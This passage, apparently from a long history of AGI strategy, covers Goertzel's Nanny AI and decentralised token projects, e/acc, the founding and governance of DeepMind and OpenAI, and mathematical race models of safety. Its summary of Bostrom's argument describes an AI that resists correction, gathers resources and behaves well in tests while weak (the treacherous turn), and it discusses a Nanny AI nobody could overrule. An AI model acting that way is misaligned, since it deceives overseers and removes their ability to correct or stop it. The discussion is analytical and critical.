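Goertzel offered this as an idea worth considering, without firmly committing to it. Even so, it is a strange proposal from the leading advocate of open development. The Nanny would hold more power than any company or government, and the technologies it would have to suppress would surely include other people's AGI projects, such as OpenCog. Its goals would also have to stay the same for two centuries, although he had argued in 2010 that nobody could guarantee this with a realistic amount of computing power.

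He did include some protection for the public. The Nanny would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and it would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its goals. But nobody could overrule it if it misjudged the majority's wishes. The proposal makes more sense as a consequence of openness, because if everybody has the code for early AGI, a vote to pause is useless unless something can enforce it everywhere.

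### SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance

In 2017 Goertzel co-founded SingularityNET, a commercial venture based on the case for openness. It is an online marketplace where developers can offer AI services, such as a program that recognises objects in photographs, and charge for them in the network's own cryptocurrency token. Programs can also buy services from one another. Goertzel hoped that a more general intelligence might grow out of many such services working together, without any one company owning it.

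In 2024 SingularityNET joined two similar projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance. They agreed to merge their tokens into one, which still trades under Fetch.ai's symbol, FET. CUDOS, which rents out computing power from a decentralised network, joined later that year. In the talk announced in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Path to Robust deAGI*, Goertzel argues that a decentralised network can prevent any single corporation or state from taking control of AGI.

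Goertzel's teams at two companies, SingularityNET and TrueAGI, are writing Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog. Anyone can copy its code, but holding Artificial Superintelligence Alliance tokens gives people little say over what the teams write next. Blockworks' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Token Transparency Filing* found no public record of what code the token holders' organisation owns, and no broader right for token holders to direct the companies.

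People with more money can buy more votes on how Fetch.ai is run. According to Blockworks, anyone who has staked FET (locked it up to help secure the network) can vote on Fetch.ai's rules and upgrades. A proposal passes if it gets more than half of the votes and fewer than a third are vetoes, so a group with a third of the votes can block any proposal and one with just over two thirds can pass any proposal. If holders of only 30% of the staked tokens vote, a group needs just 10% of all staked tokens to block a proposal and a little over 20% to pass one. Of the six people Blockworks lists on the board of the Fetch.ai Foundation, four also work for the Fetch.ai company, including its chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, who was a founding investor in DeepMind.

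**Computing power belongs to whoever owns the machines.** CUDOS can spread the work across machines with many owners, which makes it harder for any one owner to shut the network down. But it doesn't reduce the amount of hardware that a very capable model needs, and the frontier companies have far more hardware.

The Alliance began to break up in October 2025, when Ocean resigned from the Singapore company behind it. Cryptonews' *Ocean vs. Fetch.ai Turns Ugly* reported Sheikh's accusation that Ocean had secretly created tokens and converted them into 286 million FET, worth about $84 million. Ocean denied misusing anything and said its treasury was intact. A related lawsuit was still pending in New York when Blockworks compiled its filing. The three organisations had shared a currency for less than two years, which is discouraging for a plan to have thousands or millions of people govern a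 superintelligence.

In September 2026 a thief got into SingularityNET's cloud infrastructure. The bridge that moves tokens between blockchains accepts valid digital signatures as proof, and according to Rekt, valid signatures authorised the false tokens. Protos' *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* put the thief's realised profit at about $2.25 million and reported that most of the signing keys had not changed afterwards. According to BTC-ECHO's *AGIX, FET, WMTx*, Fetch.ai immediately stopped the conversion of SingularityNET's tokens into FET and suspended its own bridge. That was sensible, but one company's decision took effect for everyone, and the defenders, like the thief, had used the network's central points of control.

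The Alliance has built a marketplace, a directory where AI agents can find one another, a small language model and several developer tools. ASI:Chain, its planned blockchain for AI programs, was still at the developer-network stage when DL Research published an interview about it. None of this is AGI, and a handful of large companies produced the most capable AI during the same period.

### Replying to "everyone dies"

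In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their case for stopping AGI development. Goertzel replied that October, repeating his 2010 complaint that they move from "might kill everyone" to "almost certainly will" without justifying the step. He also thinks that intelligence and values develop together, so an AGI capable of improving itself would tend towards complexity and good relationships rather than the pursuit of one goal. In support, he argues that mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans extend their compassion further still.

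The animals are weak evidence because mammals raise their young and many live in groups, so natural selection favoured compassion in them for reasons that don't apply to a machine. He also mentions that developers can influence the values of language models through training. This suggests that people can teach a machine good values, but the same training could teach it bad ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence brings good values by itself.

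One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares's claim covers only superintelligence built with something like current techniques. Goertzel thinks that larger language models won't lead to AGI, and he is designing Hyperon to reflect on itself and act morally. Their claim could therefore be true and not apply to Hyperon, but Goertzel would still have to show that Hyperon is different in the ways that matter for safety.

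In his 2026 debate with Shapira, who thinks AI may well kill everyone, Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis "dishonest and misleading". The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Shapira argued that everyone lives on the same game board, so one agent's success can mean another's failure. Goertzel found this a childish way to look at the universe. But he also said he had tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would probably become compassionate even if it started out nasty, and that he hadn't "quite managed to yet". This doubt puts him much closer to Shapira than his criticisms suggest, and it implies that who shapes a superintelligence at the start matters a great deal.

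In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the frontier companies to slow down. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, found Amodei's worry sincere but mixed with self-interest and elitism. He argued that people do not divide into good and bad, and that competition for limited resources can make anyone grandiose, himself included, so it is a mistake to look for the right group to entrust with AGI. His argument is a good reason not to trust one company with AGI, but also a reason to hesitate before giving it to everybody, because some people will be grandiose at any given moment.

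### Effective accelerationism

Objections to central control reached a much larger audience through effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose supporters want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. The movement's earliest known record is a newsletter that four pseudonymous writers published in May 2022. *Forbes* later identified the best known of them as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. By 2023 the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had added "e/acc" to their social media profiles.

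The e/acc movement shares Goertzel's fear that regulation will hand AI to a small elite, but its supporters have different reasons for wanting to develop AGI quickly. They generally consider the risk of extinction negligible, whereas Goertzel has always accepted that it is real. Many of them are libertarians who expect AGIs to behave best when they compete in a free market. Goertzel wants democratic governance, and he worries that automation will cause unrest in countries that can't afford to pay people a basic income. He would consider it a failure if a few rich companies ended up in charge of AGI, which could easily happen in a free market, but e/acc supporters might not.

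They also disagree about what the technology is for. Verdon wants civilisation to use ever more energy, and some of the movement's thinkers are relaxed about machines replacing people. Goertzel would like to become superhuman himself, but he wants people to be able to remain human if they prefer.

Prakash Narayanan, who once used the e/acc label and later dropped it, defended the market argument in November 2026 in Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He expects AI to begin improving itself within a year but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single AI can take control of the future. But paying customers constrain an AI only while it needs money from people, and nothing about a market prevents AIs from earning and spending most of the money. Narayanan also gives a 5% chance that every human body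 will have been discarded for silicon by 2050, so his estimate of zero depends partly on what he counts as doom.

### What openness cannot take back

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or add a safeguard for every user at once. It loses both abilities if it publishes the model, because other people will then have copies. They can also retrain those copies to remove any safeguards built into them.

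Goertzel thinks open AGI would be safer for much the same reasons that open-source software often is. When outsiders can read a program, they find its flaws sooner, and its users install the repaired version because the flaw puts them at risk. This works well for accidents but not for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to attack a power grid will keep the version that helps them do it. Yet Goertzel wrote in 2010 that he was much more worried about nasty people using early AGIs for destruction than about hard takeoffs.

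Because a public release cannot be undone, it also undermines the last step of his plan, in which humanity would study early AGIs and then decide what to do, perhaps pause. If the early AGIs are public, any group that dislikes the decision can continue from where the others stopped.

One serious reply is that secrecy is not very reversible either, since thieves can steal a closed model and employees can take its ideas to a rival. This weakens the case for secrecy, but a possible theft in two years is still better than a release today if people use that time to prepare. Another serious reply is that concentration of power can be permanent too. A small group that controls the only superintelligence might never give it up, and then no one could correct its mistakes.

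Which danger is worse depends mostly on whether people with AGI can defend themselves against others who have it. If an attacker has to overpower everyone else, a world with many AGIs is safer than a world with one. If one person with an AGI could release an engineered disease that nobody can stop, a million well-meaning owners wouldn't help much. Defence might work against some kinds of attack but not others, and one kind that it can't stop could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

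Goertzel's case is therefore strongest for the toddlers and robot maids, which are too weak to do permanent harm but could teach outsiders a lot. It gets weaker as the systems approach human level. He expects AGI in about 2029 and superintelligence within months of that, so the public would have very little time to study a dangerous system before it became much more dangerous. Testing each system privately before publishing it would help, but someone would have to control it in the meantime, and Goertzel does not trust any small group to do that.

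## DeepMind and OpenAI are founded to build AGI safely, 2010 to 2018

Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, but DeepMind, the London company he co-founded in 2010, took nearly the opposite approach to Goertzel's. It set out to build AGI in one place, with investors' money and, in its early years, very little publicity. The Singularity Institute wanted much the same arrangement for its Friendly AI team but could not afford to hire one.

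### Legg, Hassabis and the Summit

Accounts differ on what first interested Legg in AGI. According to one that Wei Dai relied on, it was a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg pointed to Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he read in about 2001. The book convinced him that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially for decades, and he came to think there was an even chance of AGI by 2028.

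Legg then wrote a doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), in the group of Marcus Hutter, whose AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent. The Singularity Institute gave him a prize for his research. Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for more. An agent scores well by collecting reward, whatever the reward is for. The definition therefore puts no limit on how dangerous a highly intelligent agent could be, and Legg ended his thesis by urging people to prepare carefully.

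In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century, narrowly ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction, he answered maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and added that nobody had a good estimate. TIME reported in 2023 that he also talked to job applicants about the risks. Lila Ibrahim, who became DeepMind's chief operating officer, worried about her children's future after those conversations.

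According to the online biography *Shane Legg*, Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where Legg was a postdoctoral researcher. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer before turning to neuroscience. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family, and went to America to look for money.

In *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, as summarised in Millicosm's *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. Hassabis has said in interviews that he expected to get about a minute with Thiel at a party, so he found out beforehand that Thiel had played chess as a junior, and talked to him about why the knight and the bishop are so evenly balanced. Thiel invited Hassabis and Legg back to make a proper pitch. The two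 accounts are compatible, since the introduction and the conversation about chess could both have mattered.

Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, gave Yudkowsky similar credit in a February 2023 tweet that Smoking Robot (2023) reprinted. He wrote that Yudkowsky had "helped deepmind get funded" and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing, because by then Yudkowsky wanted people to stop building AGI, but his claim about DeepMind matches Mallaby's account.

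Thiel liked DeepMind partly because almost nobody else did. LessWrong's *Book review* of Mallaby's biography notes that by late 2012 he had refused to invest more because he considered the company too expensive and too mainstream. Jaan Tallinn's fund joined the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

### One effort, well ahead

Hassabis liked to compare DeepMind to the Apollo programme. In a 2022 episode of the company's podcast, he said he had always imagined that when AGI was close, the best course might be to pause work on making the systems more capable. Leading scientists and mathematicians would then study them in minute detail and perhaps prove things about them.

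This plan explains why someone worried about AGI might want a single concentrated effort. A project that is years ahead can stop for a year and still finish first, but one with a rival three months behind would lose its lead, possibly to a less careful developer. The plan works only if the project has a large lead and its owner lets it use that lead for safety. Google, which had a business to run, bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI was founded as a rival in 2015.

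### What DeepMind asked of Google

Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for around $650 million. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about the sale, but he disliked raising money and wanted to get on with the science. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, tried to stop the sale because he didn't want Google's co-founder Larry Page to control the future of AI.

DeepMind's founders asked Google not to use the company's technology for military purposes and to have an ethics board oversee its use. Such a board can restrain an owner only if it can overrule the owner, and Google did not publish the board's powers or the names of its members.

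The board met at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in August 2015 and apparently never met again. Musk was a member, although two months earlier he had agreed to help Altman set up a competitor to DeepMind. DeepMind's founders had wanted outsiders who understood AI and had enough standing to confront Google, but such people were also likely to have AI plans of their own.

After asking in 2014 for a board to watch over Google, DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build, and one of their proposals was a structure that nonprofits use. *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), Slashdot's excerpt of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the negotiations were over. He also said that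 an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

The founders probably could not have won. Google owned the company and, according to *Deepmind google independence tensions negotiations wsj report*, was paying for its large losses. The founders could threaten to leave, but Google would have kept the computers and most of the research. They should have insisted before the sale, when they could still refuse it.

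The limit on military work has also weakened. In 2018, after its staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Google publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that pledge in February 2025. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Google to reconsider. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned over the deal, and a group of London staff began trying to form a union. Because the 2014 terms are not public, outsiders can't tell whether the deal breaks them or they had already lapsed.

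Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role* reports that he said he made the change because AGI was close. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Engineers told Nolan that DeepMind was losing its independence, and Google replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Hassabis had planned for DeepMind to consider a pause as AGI approached, but he no longer runs the teams that would have to stop.

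### How the worry became respectable

When Google bought DeepMind, few academics wanted to be associated with fears about superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher and former member of the Extropians' mailing list, changed that with *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in July 2014. Its central argument goes roughly like this:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.
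2. Whatever its goal, an agent will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping the same goal and acquiring resources.
3. So a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal has reason to resist correction.
4. While it is still weak, it does best by behaving well, because people would otherwise change it or switch it off. Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of good goals.
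5. If it becomes powerful enough that nobody can oppose it, people cannot undo the mistake.

Step 4, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn, directly challenges Goertzel's plan to learn about AGI from artificial toddlers. It applies only to a system that understands its situation and plans ahead, so researchers may still learn a lot from systems that can do neither. Step 5 depends on one system pulling far ahead, which Hanson disputed.

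Yudkowsky had already made most of the arguments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom added careful definitions, openly acknowledged much uncertainty, and published with an academic press. He also avoided the word "singularity", objecting to its "techno-utopian connotations". Musk recommended the book to his followers in August 2014 and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman praised it in a February 2015 blog post that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

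In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, held a private conference in Puerto Rico that brought people who worried about superintelligence together with leading AI researchers from universities and companies. The institute also published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI robust and beneficial. DeepMind's three founders signed it, along with Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer the institute divided about $7 million among 37 research teams.

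The letter was mild enough for almost anyone in the field to sign. Its key sentence was "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and nobody had to believe in an intelligence explosion to agree with that. This made it much easier for a young researcher to work on AI safety. But the signatories took no position on who should build AGI, or whether anyone should. A reader of Bostrom could conclude that people should slow down, or that they should hurry to build AGI before someone worse did. Within five months of the conference, Altman was proposing to compete with Google.

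### "Someone other than Google"

Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. Musk later sued him over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a business, and the lawsuit made public many of the founders' emails, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could stop the development of AI. His reasoning was short:

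1. People almost certainly cannot stop it.
2. If it will happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.
3. So perhaps Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world.

This is the safety-minded builder argument with a named rival. Altman gave no evidence for step 1, and he had considered whether people could stop AI but not whether they could slow it. Step 2 also leaves out the effect of entering the race. A second well-funded project gives Google a reason to go faster, which could reduce safety more than a better winner would improve it.

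In June Altman proposed that the group create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a distributed future seemed the safest. Safety would be a "first-class requirement". Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz would govern the foundation. These five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The plan was meant to spread power widely, but it gave a great deal of power to five rich men from the American technology industry, at least until they chose to share it.

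Musk has often said that OpenAI exists because of a quarrel with Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital minds. In the emails, Altman makes the first proposal, though the quarrel may explain why Musk was receptive. The dates also show that Musk had thought of a rival before he saw DeepMind's ethics board in August.

OpenAI's founders repeatedly expressed fear of DeepMind in their correspondence. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of building a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and told his colleagues that it was better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. Three days later he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires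 are terrified* found Hassabis to be one of the main themes of the court documents. DeepMind's founders thought the safest arrangement was a single careful project well ahead of everyone else, which was the outcome OpenAI's founders feared most.

OpenAI and DeepMind competed for staff from the beginning. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Musk had also insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding commitments instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI later said he had donated less than $45 million and others more than $90 million.

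### How open OpenAI meant to be

Musk and Altman drafted the opening of the announcement together. According to *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, Musk largely wrote the mission. The emails support this, since Altman kept Musk's first sentence word for word. It described a nonprofit that would advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, with no obligation to make money. Both drafts included the aim of spreading AI technology as broadly as possible. In the published announcement, OpenAI encouraged researchers to publish their work and promised to share any patents with the world.

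Within three weeks, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. The writer recommended *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the essay's argument for his colleagues: if AI improves itself very quickly, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps any unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe one first.

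Sutskever didn't dispute this. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer, and that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. It was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup".

The founders did not keep this entirely secret. In March 2016 a fact-checker at *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, proposed replying that it was for now, but that it might later hold back a dangerous technology. He also gave a reason for openness unrelated to hiring, which was that many agents with about the same capabilities can keep any one bad actor in check. This is essentially Goertzel's argument, and it has the same weakness against attacks that no defender can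 stop.

Openness meant to balance power matters most when the technology is most powerful, whereas a company that is open in order to attract researchers can stop once it has them. OpenAI's later behaviour fits the recruitment motive better. By October 2022 Altman was proposing to release a language model that people could run on their own computers, partly because this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traces a related change in the company's tax filings. In 2024 the company cut its mission to a single sentence about benefiting all of humanity, with no mention of safety.

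### Money, and who would control AGI

By 2017 OpenAI's researchers thought that the size and speed of their experiments mattered most. Sutskever told Musk in June that the smallest computing cluster a lab needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times larger. In July he asked to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and estimated that AGI would need less than $10 billion in hardware. With enough funding, he wrote, they had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Vinge had used the phrase "initial conditions" in 1993 to describe the freedom humans would have as the machines' initiators.

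Donors were unlikely to give that much. In 2016 Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million if OpenAI promoted Microsoft's products. Musk said the terms made him nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the requirement. In July 2017 Brockman described a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company in 2018, and then, at an unknown date, to a government project. According to notes that Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis took of a talk with Altman, Karnofsky objected to the for-profit plan and may have offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

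The for-profit plan raised the question of control. Musk wanted to appoint four directors, while Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three seats between them. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly as the board grew:

- With seven directors, Musk's four seats are a majority.
- With twelve, they are a third.
- With sixteen, they are a quarter, which he called his minimum comfort level.

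However, a new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block a newcomer. If Musk's four appointees followed his wishes, he could keep his majority indefinitely by blocking new directors.

Brockman and Sutskever objected in an email on 20 September 2017. They reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he feared Hassabis might create one. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to". They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of money had kept them from raising the issue of control earlier. Musk replied within ten minutes that he'd had enough, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

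OpenAI remained a nonprofit for the time being. In January 2018 Musk said that it was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, agreed. Karpathy put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, excluding computing, and argued that if OpenAI could not compete but kept publishing, it might be making things worse by helping Google for free. He and Musk thought OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla. That did not happen, and Musk left OpenAI's board in February.

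### The Charter's promise to step aside

Brockman answered Musk's January message by calling the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool. He wrote that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. About ten weeks later, in April 2018, OpenAI made a similar commitment publicly.

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It still published most of its research, but it now officially expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, a view Sutskever had held privately in 2016.

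The most unusual promise was that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI feared that a race late in AGI development might leave no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

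If rivals believed this promise, a careful project could spend longer on testing, knowing that OpenAI would not overtake it and that OpenAI's researchers and computers would help. The race would end with one large effort that had time to spare, which is what Hassabis had wanted for DeepMind. OpenAI's founders had started a second project to prevent a single winner, but three years later they promised to help create one if that winner was good enough.

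But the promise is vague at nearly every point where OpenAI might want to get out of it. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and takes safety seriously. It also estimates the rival's chances, presumably without access to the rival's best models. "Success" could mean building AGI at all or building it safely, which might be much less likely. The word "might" leaves OpenAI free to choose another trigger. OpenAI also did not say whether "assisting" means handing over computers or just sending advice, which would help much less.

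The trigger also works badly in a crowded field. Suppose that three careful rivals each have a 30% chance of building AGI within two years, and that their chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

OpenAI would be in a very tight race, but it would not have to step aside because no single rival would have reached 50%. The example treats the trigger as a fixed rule, which OpenAI was careful not to do, but the wording gives OpenAI no reason to act sooner.

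The Charter's principle of technical leadership creates another difficulty. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. A company that follows this principle will usually be close to AGI when a rival is. It can then say that the rival did not get close "before we do", or that a little more effort would put it back in front. By then, its investors and employees would also have a lot to lose if it stopped.

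OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the promise. It came closest in November 2023, when the directors who had just dismissed Altman approached Anthropic about a merger. Anthropic declined, and Altman was back within days. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, is still the obvious candidate. Its chief executive has said that AI at roughly this level could arrive within a year or two, so by his estimate the probability condition may well hold. OpenAI could reply that it is just as close, or that it does not consider Anthropic careful enough.

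The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company no longer repeats the promise. The nearest substitute, in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Everyone might pause together under this arrangement, which would be better than one company dropping out while others race on. But it does not specify what would trigger a pause, and OpenAI does not promise to stop competing. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes slightly too far, since the company has not withdrawn the Charter, but a rival should not count on a promise that OpenAI's chief executive leaves out of a new list of principles.

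Altman may have left out the old commitment on principle. Euronews also quotes him comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and arguing that the remedy is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this has a principled reason not to help a single project win. The belief is also convenient for the head of a company that would otherwise have to consider giving up. Altman promised in the new principles to be transparent about when, how and why they change, but he did not explain why the old commitment was missing.

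## Why fewer builders might be safer, and the objections

Hassabis wanted one effort far ahead of the rest, and OpenAI's Charter promised to help a careful rival instead of competing with it. Both plans assume that AGI is safer when fewer groups are trying to build it. Two years before OpenAI existed, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a short mathematical model of the reasoning behind that assumption. Shulman was a research fellow at MIRI when he worked on it.

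### A race in which caution costs speed

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team draws a capability *c* at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the teams' enmity. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much ability matters. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution gains a team only one point in the race, which rarely changes who wins.

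Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
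2. Winning is worth *s*, and losing to a rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ.
3. With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/*n*.
4. The teams are in equilibrium when the gain equals the cost, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*.

Rearranging gives the paper's result, with *s* capped at 1:

*s* = μ/(*ne*)

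With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.5 when there are two teams and *s* = 0.2 when there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. A team with many rivals probably won't win, so its precautions probably won't matter and it loses little by cutting them, but cutting them still gives it as large an advantage as before.

Lowering enmity works as well as removing teams. If *e* falls to 0.4, five teams go back to *s* = 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

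The high figures depend on teams that hate losing as much as they hate disaster. If winning is instead worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −4, five teams would take every precaution. These values are equivalent to setting *e* to 0.2, because only the relative sizes of the gaps between them matter.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two states that each choose whether to race or pause. If both fear catastrophe enough, pausing is in each one's own interest, and if neither does, both race. In between, each state may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the state that is ahead may pause while the other races to overtake it. The outcome depends on how bad the states' leaders think a catastrophe would be, and they may be wrong.

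### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to keep up. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it keeps only as much safety as its lead over the second team allows. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

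| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Two mildly hostile teams are perfectly safe until each learns how capable it is, after which disaster is more likely than not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) somewhat supports the idea that weakness leads competitors to take risks, although the race was short and the finding came from exploratory analysis.

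An exception to the rule that fewer teams are safer is that extra teams can help when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond.

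The models differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't react, so information only helps them decide whether to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's sprint by sprinting too, but that threat deters the rival only if they would see the sprint in time. AI companies watch each other's releases and adjust their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation. It supports requiring the companies to disclose what their unreleased models can do.

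### What a careful newcomer does to the race

Anyone who founds a company to make AGI safer also raises *n*, the number of teams. With μ and enmity (*e*) both at 1, adding a fifth team lowers the other four teams' safety from 0.25 to 0.2, and the new team's safety is also 0.2 if it is trying to win. To cancel this effect, the new team would have to reduce enmity by a fifth. A third team joining two others would have to reduce it by a third.

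Suppose the newcomer refuses to cut corners and keeps *s* at 1 while four rivals choose 0.25. It does almost no harm, but to win, its capability has to exceed that of its strongest rival by more than 0.75, which happens about once in 5,000 races. In this model, a team can make a difference by winning only if it seriously threatens the others, which gives them a reason to cut their own precautions.

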